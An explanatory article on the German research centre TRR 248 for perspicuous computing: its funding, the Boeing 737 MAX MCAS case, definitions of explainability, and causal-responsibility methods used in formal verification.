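# The Center for Perspicuous Computing (TRR 248): what perspicuity means and how the centre pursues it

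## What is the Center for Perspicuous Computing, and what problems was it founded to solve?

The Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC) is a German research network that studies how to build computer systems that can explain their own behaviour. Saarland University in Saarbrücken and TU Dresden lead it. "Perspicuous" means clear and easily understood, and the centre uses the word for systems whose behaviour people can understand when they need to. Most of its members are computer scientists, who work with psychologists, lawyers and philosophers.

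The centre's official name is Transregional Collaborative Research Centre 248, "Foundations of Perspicuous Software Systems". The German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public funder of basic research, has funded it since January 2019 under a programme that supports large joint projects for up to twelve years. The centre received about 11 million euros for its first four years, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Software systems should explain their own behavior* (2021). The DFG granted about 13 million for the second period, which runs to the end of 2026. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Collaborative Research Center on Perspicuous Computing receives another double-digit million amount* gives the split as eight million for Saarland and five million for Dresden. The third and last period runs from 2027 to 2030. TU Dresden's press release of 26 November, *Für verständliche und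 kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme* (2026), puts that grant at about 13 million as well; the researchers had applied for about 12.5 million. The total over twelve years is roughly 37 million euros.

The DFG's project record, *Foundations of Perspicuous Software Systems*, also lists the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and TU Wien. The Dresden release adds the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and partners in Freiburg and Braunschweig. The centre had about 80 researchers during the second period, 50 of them PhD students, and now has about 100. Holger Hermanns, who holds the chair of dependable systems and software at Saarland University, was its spokesperson until December 2024. Raimund Dachselt, professor of multimedia technology in Dresden, took over in January 2025.

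### Systems, models and proofs

The centre studies cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft and power plants, in which software senses and controls physical processes. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), the report of a seminar held that January at Schloss Dagstuhl, gives several reasons why such systems are becoming harder to understand. The physical processes they control have become more complex. The software runs in many places at once and combines discrete steps with continuous quantities such as speed. Parts join and leave while the system is running, as cars do on a road or households on an electricity grid, and some systems keep learning and adapting after delivery.

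Engineers cope with this complexity partly through formal models, which describe mathematically the states a system can be in and how it can move between them. Formal verification checks mathematically whether such a model satisfies a stated requirement, such as that a drill never moves while the guard is open. If the requirement fails, the checking program can return a counterexample, which is a possible run of the system that violates the requirement. If the requirement holds, the program can return a certificate, which is evidence that someone else can check independently.

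In the seminar report, Dimitri Bohlender of RWTH Aachen University pointed out that a proof of this kind holds only for the requirement as written, and only if the model accurately captures what the program does on the real hardware. His example was an industrial controller that drills holes in workpieces. Such controllers restart after a power cut, or when the program hangs and a watchdog timer resets them. The programmer decides which values survive a restart. If the drill's position is not among them, the drill may make an unintended movement when it starts up and injure someone within reach, even though the same program could never cause this in uninterrupted operation. The machine could therefore be dangerous despite a correct proof that ignores restarts. Bohlender noted that keeping every value does not solve the problem either, so he and a colleague included restarts in the model and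 had the computer search for a set of retained values that is provably safe.

Models also diverge from the systems they describe. Mathias Blumreiter of Hamburg University of Technology observed in the same volume that engineers often see behaviour that their model does not include, because a requirement was vague or because they kept developing the system without updating the model. They then cannot use the model to explain what happened or predict what will happen next.

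The centre therefore studies a system's whole life, which it divides into design time, when engineers build it; run time, when it operates; and inspection time, when somebody examines it after a malfunction or to improve it. An engineer at design time can spend days on a counterexample, but a driver at run time may have only seconds. An accident investigator at inspection time depends on whatever the system recorded.

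### The founding diagnosis

Hermanns explained the reasoning behind the centre in a keynote at the Dagstuhl seminar, in the month the centre's funding began. He wrote in the keynote's abstract that computer programs take part in more and more decisions that affect people, while our understanding of how these programs interact, and of what causes a particular automated decision, lags far behind. The centre's website describes an "explosion" of opportunities for software-driven innovation that comes with an "implosion" of human opportunities to understand and control the results.

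According to Hermanns, the root cause is that present systems are designed without "built-in concepts to explicate their behaviour". A controller that brakes a car, for example, does not produce an account of which sensor reading and which rule led to the braking command unless someone designed it to. Without that account, anyone who later wants to explain the command has to reconstruct what led to it from outside the system. If Hermanns is right about the cause, the problem should be fixed when the system is built.

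The diagnosis combines three complaints that call for different remedies. One is that computer systems are opaque even to specialists. Hermanns called it virtually impossible for technology experts to give scientifically well-founded answers about the exact reasons for a decision. Saarland Informatics Campus went further, stating that no expert can understand whether, how and why many of these systems work. That is press-release language, and Hermanns himself qualified it in the same release, saying that people call software a black box partly because its content is the manufacturer's intellectual property. Better methods of analysis help with complexity, but they help much less when a company keeps its code secret. In that case, the remedy has to come from law or from measurements taken from outside the system.

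Unexpected behaviour is a separate problem, because a system can surprise its users even when its makers fully understand it. An operator who sees a drill move after a power cut, for example, needs to know at once whether this is a fault. Hermanns complained that systems offer no support for making their behaviour plausible to users.

The last complaint concerns responsibility for a malfunction. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, somebody has to establish why the error occurred and who is liable. Knowing the cause is necessary for deciding liability but not sufficient. An investigator may trace the accident to one line of code and still have to decide whether the supplier who wrote it, the manufacturer who approved it or the owner who skipped an update is liable for the damage.

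### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Hermanns saw the lack of understanding as central to both the diesel exhaust emissions scandal and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners. The crashes can hardly have prompted the centre, whose funding began two months after the first and two months before the second. They are still a good test of his diagnosis, because investigators later went through the manufacturer's files. The most detailed official account of the aircraft's development used here is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they received an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

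The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted differently, which made it less stable in certain flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor near the nose indicated too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would activate repeatedly unless the pilots knew how to disable it.

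On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Denpasar to Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next day's crew lacked an important clue. MCAS activated more than 20 times before their aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

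The committee found that a good deal of this came from information that Boeing kept to itself, not just from complexity, and called it a "culture of concealment". In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. A few hours later Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, for permission to delete MCAS from the flight crew manual. He told the agency that the system was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it. The FAA officials who agreed did not know of the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval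 and the request.

Boeing also had a warning from its own simulator in 2012, when a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS activating without cause and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated the ten-second finding, but Boeing found no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. The committee conceded that no rule required Boeing to share them.

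Other findings fit the centre's diagnosis better. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, told investigators that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the ten-second result existed. In June 2016 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and another replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but on both fatal flights it kept running. Boeing had tested how pilots react to a moving stabiliser, but had never examined how they would react when the same broken sensor set off many other alarms at the same time. An international panel chartered by the FAA reached a similarly mixed verdict in October 2019. It found that Boeing had withheld key information and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both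 Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019). Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported that the panel also found that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the agency as one complete function, and that the documentation was extensive and fragmented.

One alarm on the aircraft was meant to alert pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error that Boeing missed in its 2015 tests, the alarm did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 but kept delivering aircraft without informing the FAA or its customers.

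On this record, withheld and disregarded information explains more of what went wrong than complexity does. MCAS can be described in a paragraph, and a Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether it was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. Complexity contributed through the way MCAS interacted with the rest of the aircraft and with the habits of its crews. Nobody can say what percentage each factor contributed. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash, including maintenance and crew performance, and one of them said at a press conference that the crash would not have happened without all nine (quoted in Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). Disclosure alone might not have been enough, since pilots' unions in the United States learned of MCAS after the Lion Air crash and the Ethiopian crash still followed.

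A built-in explanation of the system's behaviour could well have helped. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, testified to the committee that pilots needed a display showing that MCAS was on, when it engaged and what it did to the aircraft. That is close to what the centre asks of every system. But building such a display required no new science, and Boeing had a commercial reason to draw as little attention to MCAS as possible.

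Neither of Hermanns's two cases involved artificial intelligence. MCAS and the diesel cars' engine software both followed fixed rules that engineers had written. His 2019 abstract referred to "contemporary systems", but the corresponding sentence on the centre's website now refers to "contemporary IT- and AI-based systems". TU Dresden links the third funding period to the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human control of high-risk AI. Boeing could have printed the rules of MCAS in a manual, but a neural network may consist of hundreds of millions of numerical weights, as Markus Borg of the Swedish research institute RISE noted in the Dagstuhl report. He also noted that reviewing source code, a standard safety technique for cars, does not carry over directly to neural networks. Even a manufacturer that disclosed everything about such a network would have no short rule to give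 the pilots.

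## What does "perspicuous" mean, and how does it differ from "explainable"?

The Center for Perspicuous Computing quotes a dictionary entry on its home page that gives "perspicuous" two senses. The word describes writing that is "clearly expressed and easily understood", or a person who is "able to give an account or express an idea clearly". The centre's working definition applies the second sense to machines, defining perspicuous systems as computerised systems that "explicate their functioning".

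A perspicuous system must explain itself as well as be easy to understand. Anyone who looks at a bicycle's rim brake can see how it works, but the brake doesn't explain itself. The centre's German title, which appears in TU Dresden's *Grundlagenforschung für eine verständliche Cyber-Physische Welt* (2022), loses this distinction because it calls the systems "verständlich", which means only that people can understand them.

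According to the centre, present systems do not provide "explications, justifications, or plausibilisations" of their outcomes. Roughly, an explication describes how the system reached an outcome, a justification gives reasons to think the outcome is right, and a plausibilisation helps the person affected see it as reasonable. A system could supply one without the others. For example, a driver may find an account of why the car braked plausible even though something else caused the braking.

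### From explications to explanations

Under a literal reading, a system would meet the working definition if it printed a ten-thousand-line formal proof that nobody could read. The centre's programme therefore has two steps, which the DFG describes in its project record. First, formal methods produce explications, which are formal, often mathematical, structures that set out why a system behaves as it does. Second, research on user interfaces, visualisation and natural language turns these into explanations that people can use.

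Suppose a verification program finds that the industrial drill can make an unintended movement when it restarts after a power cut. Its counterexample lists the states from normal operation through the power cut to the movement, with the values of the variables in each state. That list is an explication, but an operator standing next to the machine needs something more like "the controller lost the drill's position when the power failed". To turn the list into that sentence, a person or a program has to pick out the variable that mattered, which is partly a question about causes, and leave out the rest.

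Errors can enter at this point. The verification program derives the counterexample from the model, so the list is as accurate as the model, but the sentence may not be. A badly chosen sentence might give the power cut as the only cause, and the operator would never learn that the programmer could have had the controller store the position. The DFG record calls for "deep integration" of the formal and the human-centred research, and the risk of such errors is a good reason for it.

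### A class of software qualities

Hermanns and three colleagues later gave the word a wider meaning in *Towards Perspicuity Requirements* (Sterz, Baum et al., 2021). They used "perspicuity" as an umbrella term for explainability, transparency, traceability, explicability, interpretability, understandability "and the like", and argued that these form a meaningful and distinct class of quality attributes. In software engineering, quality attributes such as speed and security describe how well a system does its work, rather than which tasks it performs.

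If perspicuity is a quality like security, a customer can write it into a contract, engineers have to weigh it against other qualities, and a tester has to check whether the product has it. Sterz and colleagues argued for this classification in a five-page paper at a workshop on requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system must do and how well. They called it a vision paper, meaning that it proposes research rather than reporting results. Its keywords include ethics and law, and the DFG record also mentions a growing number of legal rules that demand perspicuity.

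Weighing even explainability alone against a system's other qualities is a large task. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) reviewed 229 papers and discussed the results in two workshops with philosophers, psychologists and requirements engineers. They identified 57 other qualities that explainability might affect, some for better and some for worse.

Kevin Baum, a philosopher and computer scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, co-wrote the 2021 paper with three others. He distinguished some of the terms in an interview, Baum and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Kevin Baum*. Explainability concerns how and why an opaque system arrives at its decisions. Justification concerns whether a decision is correct or appropriate, which an explanation often helps to determine. Transparency means letting outsiders see such things as the training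 data, the system's formal properties and its role in reaching a decision. Baum called explainability and transparency "perspicuity properties".

Suppose a university uses software to rank applicants, and the software puts one of them near the bottom. The university might explain the ranking by saying that the software gave great weight to a low mark in mathematics. To justify the ranking, it would have to show that the mark is a good reason to reject somebody who wants to study history. It could explain the ranking perfectly and still have no justification for it. To be transparent, the university would publish the training data and say how much the ranking counts in the final decision. The applicant might still not know why the software ranked them so low.

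Baum's distinctions are useful, but other people define the terms differently. Boeing's chief technical pilot called MCAS "completely transparent" because pilots would not notice it, which is nearly the opposite of Baum's meaning. Chazette and colleagues found that researchers only sometimes treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. Baum, Baum and colleagues (2024) observed in *Transparent Transparency Developing a Scheme for Understanding Transparency Requirements* that it is often unclear what a transparency requirement in a law or standard demands.

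Hermanns also uses "perspicuity" loosely. In an interview published as Hermanns and Steffen (2025), *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns*, he said it refers to the complexity of modern systems and the challenges this poses for transparency and comprehension. In the 2021 paper, the word instead refers to the qualities that would solve this problem.

### The navigation system that leaves the motorway

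Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar found similar confusion over "explainability". Five of them, including Maximilian Köhl of Saarland University and Dimitri Bohlender of RWTH Aachen, wrote a common characterisation, which Greenyer and colleagues included in the seminar report. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) develops it in more detail.

Their example is a car's navigation system that has to find the quickest way home. At one point its route leaves the motorway and rejoins it at the next opportunity, taking a slower road in between. The driver wonders why. There has been an accident on the stretch of motorway that the route avoids. The system learned of it through the Traffic Message Channel, a service that sends traffic reports to navigation systems.

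An engineer could read the log of these messages and understand the route. The log is too long and technical for the average driver, but a symbol marking the accident on the map might be enough. The log and the symbol carry the same information in forms suited to different readers.

The group's definition of an explanation generalises from this. Let X be the explanandum, which is the thing to be explained, and let G be the target group. A representation E of some information I explains X to G if and only if any representative member of G who processes E comes to understand X. The definition of an explainable system follows. A system S is explainable by some means M, with respect to X and G, if and only if M can produce such an E. In the example, the variables could take these values:

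| Variable | Explaining the route to a driver | Explaining the route to an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| System S | The navigation system | The navigation system |
| Explanandum X | Why the route leaves the motorway | Why the route leaves the motorway |
| Target group G | Average drivers | Automotive engineers |
| Information I | There is an accident on the avoided stretch | There is an accident on the avoided stretch |
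| Representation E | A symbol on the map | The message log |
| Means M | The navigation system itself | The program that records the messages |

The word "representative" allows the definition to have exceptions. A symbol can explain the route to drivers in general even if one driver has never learned to read a map. But sometimes it is unclear who is representative. A deaf driver can't hear a spoken message, so whether the message explains the route to drivers as a group depends on whether a representative driver must be able to hear.

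Bohlender and Köhl count only true content as information. If the display showed an accident that never happened, the driver might be satisfied, but the symbol would be a made-up story rather than a faithful explanation. To avoid this, M must be a reliable source about X, and they presumed it would need deep access to the inside of S.

M can be a human expert as well as a computer. A printed manual also fits the definition, with the engineers who wrote it as the means. Bohlender and Köhl call a system self-explainable when it explains itself, so that M and S are the same.

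The difference between "perspicuous" and "explainable" therefore depends on which of the centre's definitions one uses. Under the working definition, a perspicuous system explains its own functioning. Perspicuity is then close to self-explainability and narrower than explainability, since a system that only an outside expert can explain is explainable but not perspicuous. In the 2021 paper, perspicuity is broader than explainability because it also covers transparency, traceability and other properties.

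The centre's research fits the wider meaning better. Saarland Informatics Campus describes the aim as opening the "black box" and explaining what goes on inside, "or better yet" enabling the software to explain its own behaviour. Self-explanation is thus preferred but not required. In this wider sense, a system can be perspicuous even if someone else has to make its behaviour clear to the people who need to understand it.

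The characterisation also helps clarify the distinction between explications and explanations. In the seminar report, Bohlender counted the proofs and counterexamples from the drill research as explanations for developers, whereas the centre would call them explications. Both labels fit, because an explication is already an explanation for a developer who regularly reads counterexamples, and only other groups need it translated.

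### Who decides what counts as understanding?

The Dagstuhl group considered it a central result that a system is explainable only in certain respects and to certain groups. A manufacturer who advertises an "explainable" car therefore says very little without specifying which aspects of the car are explainable and to whom. Bohlender and Köhl hoped that each field would develop its own standards for this, so that "explainable" would eventually have a clear meaning on its own.

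Who should be in the target group is a moral and legal question that the definition does not settle, so a manufacturer could meet the definition by choosing an audience that is easy to satisfy. Boeing's engineers could have explained to one another why MCAS moved the stabiliser, but after the crashes the dispute was over whether pilots should have received an explanation too.

Whether something is explainable depends on the circumstances as well as the audience. Bohlender and Köhl noted that a complicated matter may be explainable to someone with plenty of time but not to the same person in a hurry, and they planned to add contexts to their definition. Chazette and colleagues define a system as explainable to an addressee in a context if some entity can give information that enables the addressee to understand the aspect in question in that context. Under this definition, a system may be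 explainable to a driver at home but not to the same driver at motorway speed.

All these definitions rely on the word "understand", which none of them defines. The Dagstuhl group anticipated the objection that it had merely replaced one unclear word with another. It replied that what it means for a person to understand something is not primarily a question for computer scientists. They should answer it together with psychologists and cognitive scientists, and the answer will vary with the target group. The group's definition makes answering this question an explicit part of designing an explainable system.

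In the longer version, Bohlender and Köhl conceded that they had moved the elusiveness from "explanation" to "understanding". They considered understanding much more tangible, because psychologists have studied it and computer scientists have an intuition of what it means to understand a system.

Under this definition, researchers cannot call their program's output an explanation merely because they designed it as one. They have to show that it makes the intended readers understand something. Bohlender and Köhl pointed out that many explainable AI methods produce technical explanations for experts, which are inappropriate for laypeople.

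The appeal to intuition is weaker. Bohlender and Köhl wrote that when computer scientists are the target group, they are the authority on what makes them understand, but also warned that a person who thinks they understand may not. Engineers can make this mistake as easily as drivers, so the experts' own judgement cannot be the final test.

Their alternative was to look at an explanation's effects, such as whether an engineer can find and fix a bug after reading it. But they saw that if the explanation contains the fix, the engineer can apply it without understanding the bug. A harder test would be to ask about a new case, for instance by asking the driver which way the route would go if the police had already cleared the accident.

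### Is there a measure?

Researchers can compare how well explanations work for a particular group of users. In the Dagstuhl report, Francisco Chiyah Garcia, David Robb and Helen Hastie of Heriot-Watt University described their work on a conversational program that ran alongside the interface of an autonomous system. Explanations that gave several reasons increased users' understanding most, while a lot of detail was less necessary. Such a result ranks styles of explanation but doesn't give a figure for how explainable the system is.

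*How to Evaluate Explainability?* (2022) reported many evaluation methods but no consensus on the right ones, so there was no agreed way to produce such a figure. More recent work explicitly calls for measurement but does not fully provide it. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compared four earlier definitions of an explanation, including one by Köhl and colleagues. It first relaxed the standard to require only that an explanation contribute to understanding, because explaining usually takes several exchanges. It then tightened the standard by requiring that the information be provably correct and that it contribute "measurably".

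Leue and colleagues did not specify a unit or threshold for this contribution. They treated understanding as a set of abilities, from recognising content to designing it, which could be a starting point for a test. They tried out their requirements on two invented traffic scenarios, without participants whose understanding they could have measured. The demand for provable correctness is also hard to meet. They think engineers can build provably correct models of a system but concede that complete correctness is a problem for models of its surroundings. It might be possible to prove that a navigation system reacted to an accident report, but not that the report was true.

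They also mention a metric by Bersani and colleagues for quantifying a system's explainability at a given level. *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability* (2025) addresses another quality on the 2021 list. Neither measures perspicuity as a whole, and the term is so broad that a single useful score is unlikely. The university that publishes all its training data but cannot explain a ranking would score well on transparency and badly on explainability, and the rejected applicant would learn nothing from an average of the two.

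Narrower requirements are easier to test, but developers often do not get them. The developers interviewed for *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) said that real explainability requirements were vaguely worded, lacked test criteria and gave too little detail. The 2019 characterisation could help, because its variables show what a requirement has to specify. For example, "The navigation system shall be explainable" is untestable, but a manufacturer could instead require that nine out of ten licensed drivers can say, within five seconds of looking at the display, why the route has left the motorway. No definition of perspicuity can determine whether nine out of ten is enough or whether five seconds is safe at driving speed.

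## How is the research divided, and how does an explication work?

The centre has run fourteen research projects in its second period. According to CPEC's *Research*, they form three groups: Analyse & Explicate (three projects), Construct (five), and Explain & Interact (six).

Analyse & Explicate develops methods for finding out why a system behaves as it does. According to DFG's *Dynamical, Hybrid, and Probabilistic Systems*, a yes or no alone from formal verification is often unsatisfactory in practice. The researchers in this project, A12, also want to know why the answer holds and how much each state, component or parameter contributed to it.

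Construct is about building systems that people can later understand. Its project C1 develops programming tools for software that acts on the physical world, and C6 works on neural networks that choose actions. Explain & Interact draws on visualisation, language processing, psychology and law. In project E2, for example, researchers design safe ways for an automated vehicle or aircraft to hand control to a human. The group also includes a project on societal risk.

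A single project can concern more than one phase of a system's life, so the groups do not correspond to the phases. The networks studied in C6 learn at design time and act at run time, and the researchers want to use their findings about the networks' behaviour to retrain them. Engineers can use the methods of A12 at design time, and investigators can use them at inspection time.

Comprehension, inspection and certification are purposes that several groups share, not the titles of groups. Comprehension is the aim of the whole centre. Inspection is the subject of one project in Explain & Interact, "Knowledge-Driven Inspection", but an inspector would also need the causal analysis that A12 develops. No project has certification in its title. A12 comes closest because its methods produce certificates, but those are mathematical evidence about a model. A regulator certifying an aircraft makes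 a decision, and such evidence could be one of the grounds for it.

Five projects ended with the first period. One of them, A1, looked for exact analysis methods that always finish and give a correct answer, and CPEC's *A1* names A12 as its successor. A project on probabilistic causation also ended, but A12 still covers cause and effect. The DFG says the centre is widening its scope to feed the results of analysis back into engineering, study the people who deal with the systems, and respond to legal requirements. TU Dresden announced the third period without listing its projects, so the division may change in 2027.

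### From a verdict to a cause

Seven researchers, six of them in Dresden, described the centre's approach to causes in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021), a survey that the centre helped to fund. The survey starts from the certificates and counterexamples that verification programs return.

A common kind of certificate is an invariant, a statement that is true in every initial state and stays true after every possible step. For the industrial drill, it might be "the motor has power only while the guard is closed". An inspector would check that the motor has no power at the start, that the controller never switches the power on while the guard is open, and that the guard cannot open until the power is off. If all three conditions hold, the drill can never run with an open guard. Researchers began to produce certificates because verification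 programs had become so complex that people worried about errors in them.

Baier and colleagues think that certificates and counterexamples give only a "rudimentary understanding" of why a system works as it does. A certificate shows an engineer that the requirement holds, but the engineer may still not know why. Baier's lecture slides, *From verification to causality-based explications*, list the questions that remain: what causes the requirement to hold or fail, who is responsible for a violation, and to what degree.

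Even a successful proof can need explaining. Suppose engineers prove that the drill stops within a second whenever the guard opens. If a mistake in their model means the modelled guard can never open, the proof succeeds for a trivial reason. They can discover this by changing the requirement and running the program again. If it also proves that the drill speeds up whenever the guard opens, the model is wrong.

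### Three sensors and a brake

An invented example illustrates the causal methods. A brake fails if sensor A and at least one of sensors B and C give wrong readings. One day all three are wrong, and the brake fails. The question is which sensors caused the failure.

The oldest test is the but-for test, which goes back to David Hume. Under this test, something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Sensor A passes, because the brake would have worked if A had been right. Sensors B and C do not, because if only one of them had been right, the other and A would still have made the brake fail. Yet the brake would have worked if both B and C had been right.

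The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual causation" that can deal with such cases. It starts from a model in which equations determine the value of each variable. Here the equation is:

Failure = A and (B or C)

An investigator can intervene in the model by setting a variable to a chosen value, ignoring whatever would normally determine it, and working out what follows. The definition has three conditions. Both the cause and the effect must have happened. The effect must depend on the cause, meaning that some intervention on the cause would have prevented the effect. The cause must also be minimal, with no superfluous parts. If "A was wrong" is enough, then "A and B were both wrong" is not a cause.

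Halpern and Pearl's original version of 2001, their updated version of 2005 and Halpern's modified version of 2015 differ mainly in how they state the dependence condition. Baier and colleagues give a simple form of this condition for models with only true and false values, which matches the original version. A part counts as a cause if some set of other changes leaves the result unchanged, but changing the part as well reverses it. For sensor B, the other change is to correct C. The brake still fails because A and B are wrong, but if B is corrected as well, the brake works. B is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is C.

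The updated version also requires that the failure persist under every selection from the other changes. B and C each pass this check too, since there is only one other change. The modified version gives a different result because it lets the investigator hold other variables only at their actual values. C was wrong, so it has to stay wrong, and the failure remains even if B is corrected. B and C are therefore a cause together, and neither is a cause alone.

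When an engineer asks a program for "the causes" of an accident, the list it returns therefore depends on which version the program's designers chose. The choice may matter little for debugging, because all three versions direct attention to all three sensors, but it could matter a great deal to the company that supplied sensor B.

Verification researchers already use this kind of reasoning to make counterexamples easier to read. In one method that Baier and colleagues describe, a program applies the test to each true or false value in each state of a counterexample, to find those that matter most for the violation. For the drill, this could pick out the lost position from the other values in the list. Researchers have also begun to look for causes among the optional features of configurable software. A developer could then concentrate on the features responsible for a bug, and a user could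 switch one of them off.

### Dividing responsibility

The definitions so far give a yes or no for each candidate. To measure how much each part contributed, Halpern and Hana Chockler proposed a "degree of responsibility". It equals 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the part makes a difference. Sensor A needs no other change, so it has degree 1. Sensors B and C each need one other change, so each has degree 1/2. The degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of a total.

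Baier and colleagues point out that this measure ignores how many different sets of changes would give a part its influence. They turn to the Shapley value, which economists use to divide a joint profit or cost fairly among several players. Researchers also use it to estimate how strongly each input of a machine-learning model affected the output. In the example the players are the sensors. For any set S of sensors, let g(S) be 1 if the brake fails when exactly those sensors are wrong, and 0 if it works. With n players, the Shapley value of player i is:

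Sh(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [g(π≥i) − g(π≥i without i)]

The sum runs over all n! orderings π of the players, and π≥i means player i together with those who come after i in the ordering. The difference in the brackets is what i adds to that group. The Shapley value is the average of these contributions. Because the average covers every ordering, it makes no difference whether one counts the players after i or those before i, and counting forwards is easier to follow. Imagine that the sensors go wrong one at a time and note which one makes the brake fail:

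| Order in which the sensors go wrong | Sensor that makes the brake fail |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

Sensor A makes the difference in four of the six orders, so its share is 4/6, or 2/3. B and C, which the but-for test left out, have 1/6 each, so the shares add up to one.

The Shapley value is popular partly because it is the only division that satisfies a fairly simple set of conditions. But a method that divides money fairly may not divide blame fairly. Baier and colleagues accept that the number itself may have no meaning and may instead be useful for ranking causes by importance. A court could conclude from the example that A mattered more than B, but not that A's supplier owes two-thirds of the damages.

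The survey also discusses a case on which the methods disagree. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone hits first. Under Halpern and Pearl's approach, Billy's degree of responsibility is zero, because his stone never touched the bottle. Three of the survey's researchers developed a method, based on the Shapley value, that gives Suzy and Billy one half each. The survey favours equal shares because both acted in the same way on the same information. That is a reasonable view of how blameworthy they are, but an accident investigator who has to find out whose stone broke the bottle needs Halpern and Pearl's answer.

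The same method can take account of what people knew. In its "strategic" form, a group is responsible only if, at some point, it had the power to prevent the event and knew it had that power. An engineer who approved a design without knowing that it relied on one sensor might be responsible as a cause but not in the strategic sense.

### Causes that raise a probability

Many systems involve chance, and engineers often want to know what tends to cause failures rather than what caused one particular accident. In this setting, a cause is usually something that makes its effect more likely: C is a candidate cause of E if Pr(E | C) > Pr(E | not C), where the vertical bar means "given".

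Suppose each of the three sensors is wrong on one trip in ten, independently of the others. The brake then fails on 1.9 per cent of trips. The chance of failure is 10 per cent if B is wrong, compared with 1 per cent if B is right. An error in B therefore raises the probability of failure, even though correcting B alone would not have prevented the accident in the example. The chance of failure is 19 per cent if A is wrong and zero if A is right.

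The inequality alone can't distinguish cause from effect. Whenever C makes E more likely, E also makes C more likely, so a failed brake raises the probability that sensor B was wrong. Baier and colleagues therefore require the cause to come first. Even so, an earlier event can raise the probability of a later one without causing it. If damp tends to disable both sensor B and a reading lamp, a broken lamp raises the probability that the brake will fail later, but replacing the bulb won't make the brake less likely to fail.

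A warning system can use a probability-raising event even if it isn't a cause in the everyday sense. For this purpose Baier and colleagues describe "p-causes", which must meet two further conditions. The chance of failure after the event must be at least p, a threshold the engineer chooses, and practically every failure must follow such an event. If the car reads sensor A before the other two, a wrong reading from A qualifies for any p up to 19 per cent. A wrong reading from B never qualifies, because an alarm based on B would miss the 47 per cent of failures in which only A and C were wrong.

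Different kinds of cause suit different phases of a system's life. An investigator at inspection time looks backward from one event and needs actual causation. An engineer at design time looks forward and asks what could go wrong in any run. P-causes are meant for monitoring at run time. The probabilistic work was less mature in 2021, when Baier and colleagues called the study of causes "largely open" for models that combine chance with choices not determined by chance, such as a driver's decisions. The centre's completed project on probabilistic causation was meant to supply a theory for such models.

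### Limits of the method

All these answers can change if the model changes. Suppose the investigators learn that sensors B and C share a cable, and that a break in it made both readings wrong. The cable passes the but-for test on its own, which neither B nor C could do. If the investigators now divide responsibility between sensor A and the cable, each gets one half, so A's share falls from two-thirds although nothing about sensor A has changed. Whoever draws up the model therefore has some influence over who gets the blame. And if the model left out restarts, no causal analysis of the drill could identify the restart as a cause.

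Computing the answers can also take a long time. Three sensors can be ordered in six ways, but twenty can be ordered in more than two quintillion, so a program needs a faster method than listing them all. Some problems are hard with any method. One approach in the survey uses the Shapley value to measure how important each state of a system is for meeting a requirement. For requirements in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing what must happen over time, just deciding whether a state has any importance can take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

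### Neural networks that choose actions

In the sensor example, engineers wrote the rule for the brake and could put it directly into the model. Project C6 studies neural networks that learn a "policy", which assigns an action to each of the system's possible states. At run time the system only has to call the network to get its next action. According to CPEC's *C6*, this is fast but brings "severe safety and perspicuity issues".

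The group's main verification method is policy predicate abstraction. A program groups states by simple conditions, such as whether a truck has at least five packages left to deliver, instead of examining every state. It then works out which groups the policy could reach from each group. This simplified model includes everything the policy can do and possibly more. If it contains no path from a starting state to a failure, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the program adds conditions to make the model more precise and tries again, until it has proved the policy safe or unsafe.

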